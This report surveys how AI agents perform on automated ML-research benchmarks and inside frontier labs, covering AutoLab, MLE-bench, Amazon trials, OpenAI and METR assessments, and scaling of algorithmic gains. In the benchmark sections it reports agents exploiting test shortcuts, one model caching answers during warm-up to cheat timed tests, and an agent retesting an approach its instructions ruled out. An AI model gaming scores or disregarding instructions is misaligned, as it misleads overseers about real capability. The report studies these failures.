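Xu and colleagues examined all 302 zero-scoring runs by 11 models, about a quarter of the total. Some agents never submitted anything. In 9 of its 12 kernel runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took fewer than ten actions before time ran out, because it spent so long reasoning between them. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted too early, after very little exploration. In other runs the agent broke a rule, or its code was wrong or no faster than the original.

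Persistence predicted final scores better than the quality of the first attempt. This doesn't prove that persistence causes success, since a stronger model also has more ideas worth trying. A comparison of harnesses on 25 tasks is better evidence. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 in a minimal harness and 0.64 in one with an instruction not to submit its first working version, while the cost per run rose from $0.40 to $2.05. However, the harnesses differed in other ways, and GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower in the harness with that instruction than in the benchmark's default harness.

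Agents in the later study also stopped early, which had held them back on PostTrainBench. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 70 and 66 minutes per task, although the shortest time limit was two hours. Gemini's first version typically reached 84% of its eventual best score, and it went through only 2.5 versions on average. Stopping early does save money, however. GPT-5.5 averaged a score of 0.663 at $16.50 per task, while Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 at $89.90.

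Li and colleagues also had Opus 4.8 classify each model's best solution on each task, 252 in all. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. Sixteen exploited shortcuts in the test. Li and colleagues checked by hand every solution that Opus labelled novel and kept the label for only three. One of the three predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how each part of the picture was moving. The count is conservative because they did not check the other labels by hand. The tasks reward speed and accuracy rather than novelty, so a good engineer might have relied on known techniques too.

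### MLE-bench and the value of a longer run

MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. An agent earns a medal if its score reaches the bronze, silver or gold threshold derived from the original leaderboard. Agents commonly get 24 hours per competition.

*ScienceFlow* (2026), by a team at Huawei, describes a system that won medals in 70.2% of the competitions, compared with 65.3% for the best earlier published system. The new system won medals in 80.3% of the easiest competitions, 74.6% of the middle group and 44.4% of the hardest. Its whole lead came from the middle group, since earlier systems did equally well on the easiest competitions and slightly better on the hardest.

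The second half of the 24 hours added little. On the 22 easiest competitions, the medal rate was 77.3% after 12 hours and 80.3% after 24, a difference of less than one medal. The Huawei team also tested the system with parts removed. It won medals in 66.7% of these competitions when it could not return to saved versions of a project, and in 69.7% without a controller that stops unpromising jobs. Both versions had reached these rates by hour 12. However, a model can improve without crossing a medal threshold, and harder competitions may benefit more from extra time.

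Adding hardware may help more than adding time. The team estimated from its records that limiting each competition to one GPU instead of two would have reduced the overall medal rate from 70.2% to 63.6%.

### Do elaborate search strategies help?

Published MLE-bench results come from systems with different models and hardware, so they can't show how much the harness contributes. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared systems using the same model, one A100 GPU and 24 hours. Their baseline was a single coding-agent session with a few simple tools and a prompt to continue whenever it stopped. With frontier models, this baseline matched or beat four specialised harnesses, including ScienceFlow, on 30 competitions. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one specialised harness had a higher average than the baseline, but the uncertainty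 ranges for their medal rates overlapped.

Brilliantov and colleagues also compared four ways to choose a starting point for each new attempt: use the latest solution, use the best one, apply a formula that balances good solutions against rarely tried ones, or start fresh. The largest average difference between any two was 2.7 percentile points on the Kaggle leaderboard, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6. Running three agents in parallel produced slightly better solutions, but the system was worse at picking which one to submit, so the final result was about the same.

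Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, found something similar on 18 research tasks in areas such as privacy, fairness and robustness. All six of their agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor. Each agent got 100 trials per task, and each trial took at most 40 minutes on one GPU. The measure was

*improvement = (agent's score − starting score) ÷ (best possible score − worst possible score)*

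with zero for an agent that made things worse. The tree search from AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.193, and Karpathy's simple loop averaged 0.192. AIRA, another tree search, tied for last with 0.132. Runs took about 30 hours on average, and neither their length nor the number of tokens used predicted the result.

The top agents scored almost the same overall, but their results differed by task. Karpathy's loop did best where many small changes helped, but poorly where few did, because it discards any change that doesn't immediately raise the score. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts with the simple loop and explores several branches once progress stalls. It averaged 0.208, but they designed it after seeing results on the same 18 tasks, so it still needs a test on new ones.

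### The same agents on medical data

On medical tasks, Zhou and colleagues also found that simple coding agents did better than systems with elaborate searches. Their Auto-MD-bench has 15 prediction tasks, such as identifying which patients will die in intensive care or return to hospital within 30 days. Agents ran on Qwen3.8 Flash for up to 12 hours per task. Karpathy's loop averaged 0.518 and OpenAI's Codex 0.517, compared with 0.487 for simple models with fixed settings. AIDE, a tree search, scored 0.474. AI Scientist v2 scored 0.355, or 0.467 without its invalid submissions.

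The two leading agents' models were better at ranking patients, but their predicted risks were less accurate. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them should have the outcome. The calibration error measures how far a model departs from this:

*calibration error = average gap between predicted risk and observed rate, weighted by group size*

The error was 0.086 for Codex and 0.075 for Karpathy's loop, compared with 0.027 for the simple models. Three quarters of the agents' excess error came from runs that submitted patients' ranks as if they were probabilities. Submitting ranks doesn't hurt a score that depends only on the order of the patients, and many of the tasks used such a score.

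When Zhou and colleagues added calibration to the stated goal on the hospital-readmission task, the average error across agents fell from 0.172 to 0.016, and the models ranked patients about as well as before. Results varied widely between runs, but the agents could evidently produce calibrated predictions within the same time limit. The choice of language model mattered too. Codex running on Gemini 3.8 Flash had an average error of 0.029 across all 15 tasks with the goal unchanged.

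### Does experience carry over between tasks?

Researchers usually learn from one project to the next, but most tests start the agent afresh for every task. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared fresh agents with ones that kept their conversation, files and results from earlier, related tasks. Five agents worked through sequences of three to five tasks, with 30 minutes for each task. The experienced agents led by 24 points on a 100-point scale a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by 1.2 points at the deadline.

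Agents with experience led early mostly because they started faster. Kimi K3, for example, produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner with experience. Once Qin and colleagues accounted for the timing and quality of the first solution, no agent improved faster with experience than without it. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished well ahead of its version without experience, by 7.6 points, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly behind theirs. The researchers ran most comparisons only once, so small differences mean little.

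Li and colleagues also got mixed results when they gave models their own notes from an earlier AutoLab task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's notes stressed checking the rules and undoing failed changes, and the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none. Opus 4.7 spent six rounds on a caching trick from the earlier task, although the new task's inputs were mostly unique and left almost nothing to reuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried over a way to cheat, which was to work out the answer during the warm-up and return the stored result in the timed test.

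Experience may be more useful when each trial takes many hours. A nine-minute head start hardly matters in a 24-hour project, but an agent that remembers that a 15-hour run failed can save 15 hours by not repeating it. Neither study tested tasks with trials that long.

### When one trial takes 9 to 19 hours

Chandran and colleagues spent twelve weeks on Amazon's two systems. The costly one, which recommends books, made just over 60 trials, and the cheap one, which groups them, made more than 150. The costly system improved in stages:

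| Set-up | Best score | Relative to engineers' version |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' hand-tuned version | 3.79% | 1.00× |
| Agent changes only settings and architecture | 3.73% | 0.98× |
| Agent rewrites the training code | 4.17% | 1.10× |
| Second agent repairs the code before each run | 5.48% | 1.45× |
| Third agent suggests a new direction when progress stalls | 6.90% | 1.82× |

The 1.82× comes from the best of 11 test dates, and the average across those dates was 1.63×. Each set-up also built on what earlier ones had found, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain each extra agent caused.

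About 18% of the costly trials, or roughly 11, failed for technical reasons such as running out of memory. If they ran to full length, they used 100 to 200 hours of running time in total. In one case, a bug left a job running on a single GPU for more than ten hours when it should have used several. This led Chandran and colleagues to add the second agent, which reads each training script and rewrites faulty parts before the run. On its first use, it fixed 14 bugs, including three in how the work was divided between GPUs. An earlier version described the faults for the main agent to fix, but it once returned unreadable messages 14 times in a row.

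The cheap system had just as many technical failures in a single run, when 11 of 30 trials hit a ten-minute limit on evaluation. At up to 52 minutes each, they wasted less than ten hours. Whether a check before each run is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on the price of a trial:

*saving per trial = chance of a fault × share of faults caught × cost of a trial*

Suppose a trial costs $760 in the expensive system and $1 in the cheap one. These prices are invented, but their ratio is real. If 18% of trials would fail and a check before each trial catches every fault, the check saves an average of $137 per expensive trial and 18 cents per cheap one. A careful review by a strong language model could easily cost more than 18 cents. In the cheap system, Chandran and colleagues let trials fail and automatically undid the changes.

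Both systems also retried ideas already recorded as failures. The cheap system's instructions said that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) made the model worse and that the agent should not test it again. The agent tested it at least six more times, each time explaining why the situation was now different. The costly system wasted about five trials on ideas that its records already listed as failures.

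The agents also chose trials without weighing what they might learn against the cost. In the costly system, the agent proposed a type of network that needed far more memory and did not mention the extra expense. In the cheap system, it spent ten trials in a row on an extra training objective that barely helped. One simple way to compare possible trials would be

*value of a trial = chance that it changes the plan × benefit of the better plan ÷ cost*

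By this measure, a half-hour test is often a better first step than a 15-hour run, even if its result is less certain.

Agents had trouble noticing when a whole approach was exhausted. After five trials with diminishing gains, the third agent in the costly system suggested that the problem lay in the model's inputs rather than its design. The main agent then added information about which books customers buy together, and the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three trials. In the cheap system, people had to suggest new approaches.

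Agents didn't question the score either. In the cheap system, a person, not an agent, concluded that the three criteria for good groups conflicted and solved the problem with a separate step outside the model. Chandran and colleagues say the costly system could not fail this way because it had only one score, but the medical results suggest that a single score can hide the problem. No one has yet shown that gains on either of Amazon's scores improve customers' experience, although pilots are under way.

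One result does show an agent looking beyond its score. The engineers' version covered only 17% of the catalogue, because the other books had no record of being bought with another book. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed this gap in the data statistics it had been given and, without being asked, used the books' text to cover the rest.

Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight weeks of engineers' work. Their calculation appears to count wasted trials as work saved, so the true figure is probably lower.

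### Which failures come from cost

| Failure | Example | Effect of cheaper trials |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | A job that used one GPU for ten hours | Each fault wastes less |
| Forgetting | Testing 100 epochs at least six times | Each repeat wastes less |
| Poor choice of trial | Ten trials on an objective that barely helped | Each bad choice wastes less |
| Early stopping | GPT-5.5 stopping after about 70 minutes | Probably none |
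| Incomplete goal | Submitting patients' ranks as probabilities | None |

Most of these failures cost more when trials are expensive, but the expense doesn't seem to cause them, since the same mistakes occurred in Amazon's cheap system. High cost directly limits the number of attempts. The expensive system ran about 60 trials in ten weeks, compared with 150 in three weeks for the cheap one. Those 60 trials were still enough to beat the engineers' version by a wide margin, with a clear score and a harness that people had adapted to long runs.

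Amazon's two systems had different tasks, scores and harnesses, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of cost. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would give the same agent the same task at several costs per trial, with a fixed budget, and measure how much each trial improves the result.

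## Evidence from inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Amazon's longest trials took 19 hours, but frontier laboratories sometimes have to spend millions of dollars on computing to test one idea. No public benchmark covers experiments that expensive, so the evidence has to come from what OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about their own research.

These disclosures measure research that people and agents do together, whereas benchmarks test agents working alone. In a laboratory, a person usually chooses the idea, hands parts of the work to agents and judges the result. Agents can therefore speed up research that needs expensive experiments even if none of them could do that research alone.

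### How OpenAI judged its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers the use of coding agents across the company's research organisation up to August. OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) in November, with newer data and an updated method.

To see what researchers use agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output with a taxonomy by the research organisation Epoch AI. It divides AI research into six phases:

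1. Decide what to work on and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training, evaluations and hardware.
5. Analyse experiments and models.
6. Communicate findings and decisions.

In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, their output had grown in every category, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of it.

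To measure success, OpenAI had an AI agent classify researchers' real sessions. This classifier grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them, and recorded whether the agent in the session succeeded and whether a person had to step in. In the September report, OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 people.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably biases the results towards well-specified tasks, because their outcomes are the easiest to judge. The human times are also estimates. If they are too low, as a model's estimates for the speedrun records were, OpenAI's agents are handling longer tasks than reported.

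### Success on tasks of two to eight hours

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from the November report. They count only tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents do much better with help. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention, so the overall success rate was more than twice the rate for agents working alone. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction, and this helps explain how it could announce in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

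METR's time-horizon formula allows a rough comparison of these figures with benchmark results. If the midpoints of the bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling roughly every five months. On METR's own tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found faster growth and much longer horizons.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that time horizons at 80% reliability extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He argues from this gap that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice.

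The two kinds of horizon measure different things, however. METR's tasks are self-contained, while a researcher's request may depend on unwritten knowledge about the project. OpenAI also does not count a task as a success if it needed one correction halfway through. The gap is some evidence that agents struggle with loosely specified work, but part of it comes from OpenAI's stricter definition of success.

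The rise since March is similarly hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents always succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. The overall success rate would double from 23% to 46% if easy tasks grew from 18% to 69% of all tasks. Such a large shift within one length band seems unlikely, so the agents have probably improved, but perhaps by less than the table suggests.

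### Monitoring training runs and writing serving code

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a trained model for its users.

This does not fit well with the simple rule that agents do best where feedback is quick and inexpensive. Under that rule, agents should have done better on the serving code, since engineers can test much serving code in minutes, while training runs are among the most expensive experiments in AI.

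One likely explanation is that the agent's task can take little time and compute even when the experiment is expensive. An agent that monitors a training run reads the logs and reports anything unusual, which may take a few minutes and doesn't require waiting for the run to end. Serving code, by contrast, has to work within a large existing system, and a quick test may cover only a small part of what that system requires, as with GPU kernels.

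The difference between the two percentages has other possible explanations. Both cover tasks of all lengths, and monitoring tasks may be shorter. Monitoring could also be easy to get right by default. If 90 of 100 checked runs are healthy, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 90% of the time but useless. The 79% is much weaker evidence of ability if OpenAI's classifier counted such reports as successes.

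Even a perfect monitoring record would not show that agents can improve models through expensive experiments, because an agent can notice that a run is failing without knowing what to try next. The 25% figure is the more serious problem for the rule, because it suggests that agents often fail at engineering work even when much of it is quick to test.

### More agents and more experiments

The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at public prices, rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August, according to a chart described by Willison (2026). He guesses that a jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. By October the median was $2,400 a day, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. At the $150 an hour that METR used for human labour, $2,400 would pay for two eight-hour days of a person's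 work.

In mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the October figure at 5.7. Average running time therefore less than doubled, while the median researcher's spending quadrupled over roughly the same period. Much of the extra spending probably went on more expensive models or more tokens per hour.

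In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

Computing power still seems to be scarce. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall, so total use fell by only about 2%. This was evidently because researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting.

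A survey of 101 people supports the same conclusion. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff, but only 30% of its computing, to keep their frontier agents. If people value computing this highly, agents that write code faster will ease only one of the limits on research.

More activity doesn't guarantee better research. The Rundown reports that researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", plausible-looking but poor work. Finding the faults in such work takes time that agents were supposed to save. But agents have taken over a good deal of technical support. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

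### METR's assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI's data mostly describe how much agents do. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to establish whether the models themselves are improving faster.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on the estimate for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself.

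The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
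| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The result also changes with assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

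METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the comparison would understate its progress.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one employee named hiring as probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR's tentative view was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. A simple way to apply this is

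*rate without AI's contribution = current rate − 0.8 × (current rate − old rate)*

If the old rate of progress was 1 and the current rate is 1.9, the rate without AI would have been 1.18, so AI raised it by about 60%. If the current rate is 1.4, AI raised it by about 30%. Both are large effects for a company that already employed many skilled researchers, but the 80% share of the speedup attributed to AI is a judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

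Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The finding concerns well-specified tasks, because benchmarks need answers that someone can score. The 1.9× figure therefore does not show that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at research that requires judgement. It also does not show which kind of research improved the models, so it is not evidence that AI has sped up only cheap research. An expensive pretraining experiment can raise a benchmark score as easily as cheap tuning can.

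Pretraining loss could help separate the stages, because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI published its loss trend in November, and Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss has fallen over time at both companies, but larger training runs also lower it, so the curves alone can't show how much of the drop came from better methods.

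Anthropic's earlier figures show that gains can be much larger on a single test that takes little compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made a piece of training code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. This seventeenfold improvement accompanied roughly a doubling in the pace of progress on the index.

Anthropic also reported 76% success in May on its hardest and least-specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. This is evidence that agents don't need a precise specification. Still, software built from a vague description is easier to judge than research on a vague question, because someone can run the software and see whether it does what they wanted.

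### Anthropic's August report and METR's review

Anthropic's August Risk Report said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic believed that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident in this conclusion because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further improvement.

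Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two, although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

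METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, from February, finding in a May review that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected in particular to a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing, and pointed to earlier evidence that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

By early November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. As she describes the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. METR's 1.9× figure uses a different baseline. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025,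 which could exaggerate the later increase. The acceleration might be smaller if measured against the company's fastest earlier period.

### How much faster staff think they are

Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers vary more widely than estimates of overall progress:

| Evidence | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, code merged | 8× | Amount of code per person per day |
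| Anthropic, estimate for Mythos | 4× | Staff productivity |
| Anthropic, polls in October | About 12× | How much faster staff feel at their own work |
| OpenAI, survey | About 1.7× | Number of people that would make up for losing agents |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to estimate the effect on research output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the economic models he used put the increase in a researcher's total output above 2×. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The complaints about slop give some reason to doubt that the new code is as good and as concise, though they came from OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

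The 4× estimate also drew scepticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding definition, under which AI must be worth as much to a company as having its technical staff do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast without AI. The article says it is very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was providing that much.

The 12× figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra uses a simple economic model and finds that doubling overall progress could require a labour speed-up of about that size.

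The figure for OpenAI follows from its survey. A team that would give up 40% of its people to keep its agents considers 60 people with agents as good as 100 without them, and 100 ÷ 60 is about 1.7. This is hard to reconcile with 12×, even allowing for the different companies and questions. A team that had to shrink would probably let its least productive members go, so losing 40% of its staff would reduce its output by less than 40%, which lowers the estimate further. People may also feel much faster at tasks they do with agents while something else, such as access to GPUs, limits their team's output.

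### When faster people run slow experiments

An Anthropic researcher told METR in an interview that, before AI help, staff skipped some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days. They now try far more ideas. The agent doesn't need good research judgement here, because the person already has an idea and lacks only the time to test it.

Faster coding and analysis help less when the experiment itself takes longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher spends two days coding an idea and analysing the result, and that agents make this work ten times faster. If the experiment takes twelve hours, the total time falls from 2.5 days to 0.7, a speed-up of 3.6 times. If it takes two weeks, the total falls from 16 days to 14.2, a speed-up of 1.13 times.

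The researcher can partly make up for the wait by preparing other experiments in the meantime, if there are enough GPUs to run them. Agents can also make each expensive run more likely to succeed. For example, an agent that notices a fault at night can save hours of computing on every GPU in the job. Agents may therefore help considerably with expensive research even if they could not direct it.

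Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one example, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken pipeline, tested the fix, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's percentages are not comparable because OpenAI's measure would not necessarily count all such work as unassisted success.

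Agents may also be starting to contribute ideas for expensive research. OpenAI's interviewees said people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If agents' insights are holding up in a frontier model's pretraining, agents are already contributing to more than short, cheap optimisation. The interviews don't show how much people guided Codex, or whether it found those insights in small experiments before anyone tested them in a large one.

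## Whether the largest past gains could have been found in small experiments

If small experiments are enough to find insights like those that OpenAI's researchers credit to Codex, agents could do much of the searching cheaply and leave only the final test to an expensive run. Past advances in AI give some idea of how often this works. For each one, it helps to separate three questions:

- How much computing did the discovery take?
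- Would a small experiment have shown the gain?
- How much computing did it take to trust the gain in a large model?

### How much computing past discoveries used

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the arithmetic operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper. About half of the innovations took no more computing than training GPT-2, and a similar share took hardware no faster than eight H100s.

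Nine of the 36 took almost no computing to test, mostly because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a full model. Some still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides a model's training data structures among many GPUs, took few operations to test but used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Discovering these innovations took more computing than Barnett counted, since papers rarely report failed experiments and Barnett left out earlier research and most later tests at scale. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Barnett also counted all 36 innovations as equally important, which matters if a few produced most of the progress.

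### Which innovations mattered most

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a total reduction of about 22,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace that reduction to particular innovations. It gave each innovation a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the computing needed for the same performance.

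The study started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computing it took to reach the same loss. By this measure, moving the normalisation step cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.87, the AdamW optimiser by 1.67, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Multiplying the separate gains from four modern components predicts a combined factor of 3.55, but together they gave only 1.33. An agent that tests changes one at a time can therefore greatly overestimate their combined value.

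Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and older LSTM models in a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. To each type they fitted the curve

*loss = floor + A × C^(−α)*

where *C* is the computing used in training, the floor is the loss that no model can beat, and *α* sets how fast the loss falls. The Transformer had an *α* of 0.093 and the LSTM 0.067, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the budget. Its multiplier was 7.9 for models trained with about 10^15 operations, and by extrapolation 77 at typical 2017 budgets. A Transformer without the newer components had an *α* of 0.089, which suggests that those components help by roughly the same factor at every size.

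At 2023 budgets of about 10^22 operations, the extrapolation gives these multipliers:

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data ("Chinchilla" scaling) | 3.7 |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, which suit quantities that multiply. The total is very uncertain. It would be 485 if the gap between the two values of *α* were 25% smaller, and 35,860 if the gap were 25% larger. In either case, the two changes that depend on scale still account for most of the progress.

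Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, but the experiments described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* did, using recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 operations per run, better data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and better recipes 3.7, judged by scores on fairly easy benchmarks. One H100 can do such a run in about seven hours (at 40% of its peak speed, as in all the conversions here), so small experiments can reveal large gains from data. But those gains may not carry over to larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering data helped small models but became counterproductive with enough computing.

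### How a tiny gain can become a large one

A simple model of a gain that depends on scale is

*compute multiplier = (C ÷ C₀)^γ*

Here *C* is the compute the old method would use, *C₀* is the compute budget at which the two methods tie, and *γ* sets how fast the advantage grows. Setting the two methods' fitted loss curves equal gives *γ* = 1 − (old *α* ÷ new *α*), which is 0.28 for the change from LSTMs to Transformers.

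Suppose a new method has a multiplier of 1.02 in a run of 10^17 operations, which takes one H100 about four minutes. On the Transformer curve, that 2% saving lowers the loss by about 0.004 nats. Two runs of the same small model typically differ by about that much, so by Verma's formula, detecting the gain would take about 12 runs of each version. The table shows how the multiplier changes as the budget grows.

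| Operations per run | Time on one H100 | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 4 minutes | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 10^18 | 42 minutes | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.94 |
| 10^19 | 7 hours | 1.28 | 1.62 | 3.70 |
| 10^25 | About 800 years | 2.6 | 6.4 | 177 |

The new method looks harmful at budgets below *C₀*. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call innovations compute-dependent if they help large models but do little for small ones or hurt them, and compute-independent if they help about equally at every scale. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters to compare the two kinds. Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, had a multiplier of 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger. An agent working only with the smaller model would have discarded it.

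Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the result for the larger model is inconsistent. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline, 3.418 against 3.542, which should give a multiplier above 1 by the paper's definition. Multi-query attention, another tested method, made training slightly less efficient at both sizes, but its main benefit is that a finished model can produce text up to 12 times faster. A search that scores only validation loss would not detect this benefit at any scale.

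### Five advances

| Advance | Computing behind the discovery | Visible in a small experiment? | Test at large scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 operations | Yes | Successively larger language models |
| Chinchilla scaling | 1.05 × 10^23 operations | Not at a single small size | A model with 70 billion parameters |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1.19 × 10^23 operations for one modern version | Probably | Large models spread over many GPUs |
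| Muon | About 3 GPU-hours per run | Yes | A model with a trillion parameters |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Unknown | Partly | A model with 671 billion parameters |

The experiments in the original 2017 Transformer paper would take one H100 a little over a day. Sanderson and colleagues calculate that the Transformer matched the best earlier translation models using between one-fiftieth and one-twentieth of the compute. A gain that large needs little confirmation, although nobody could be sure how much larger it would become.

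The Transformer's benefit depends strongly on scale, but small experiments show it clearly. The fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues imply that the Transformer and the LSTM perform equally well at only about 10^13 operations, which take a fraction of a second on an H100. That is far below the range they measured, but it explains why even their tiny models showed a large advantage for the Transformer. The hard part was thinking of the architecture, and small experiments don't remove that difficulty.

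The same curves show that the apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline. A modern Transformer of fixed design seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, because budgets grow, but it doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Much of the later progress therefore came from one early discovery becoming more valuable as budgets grew.

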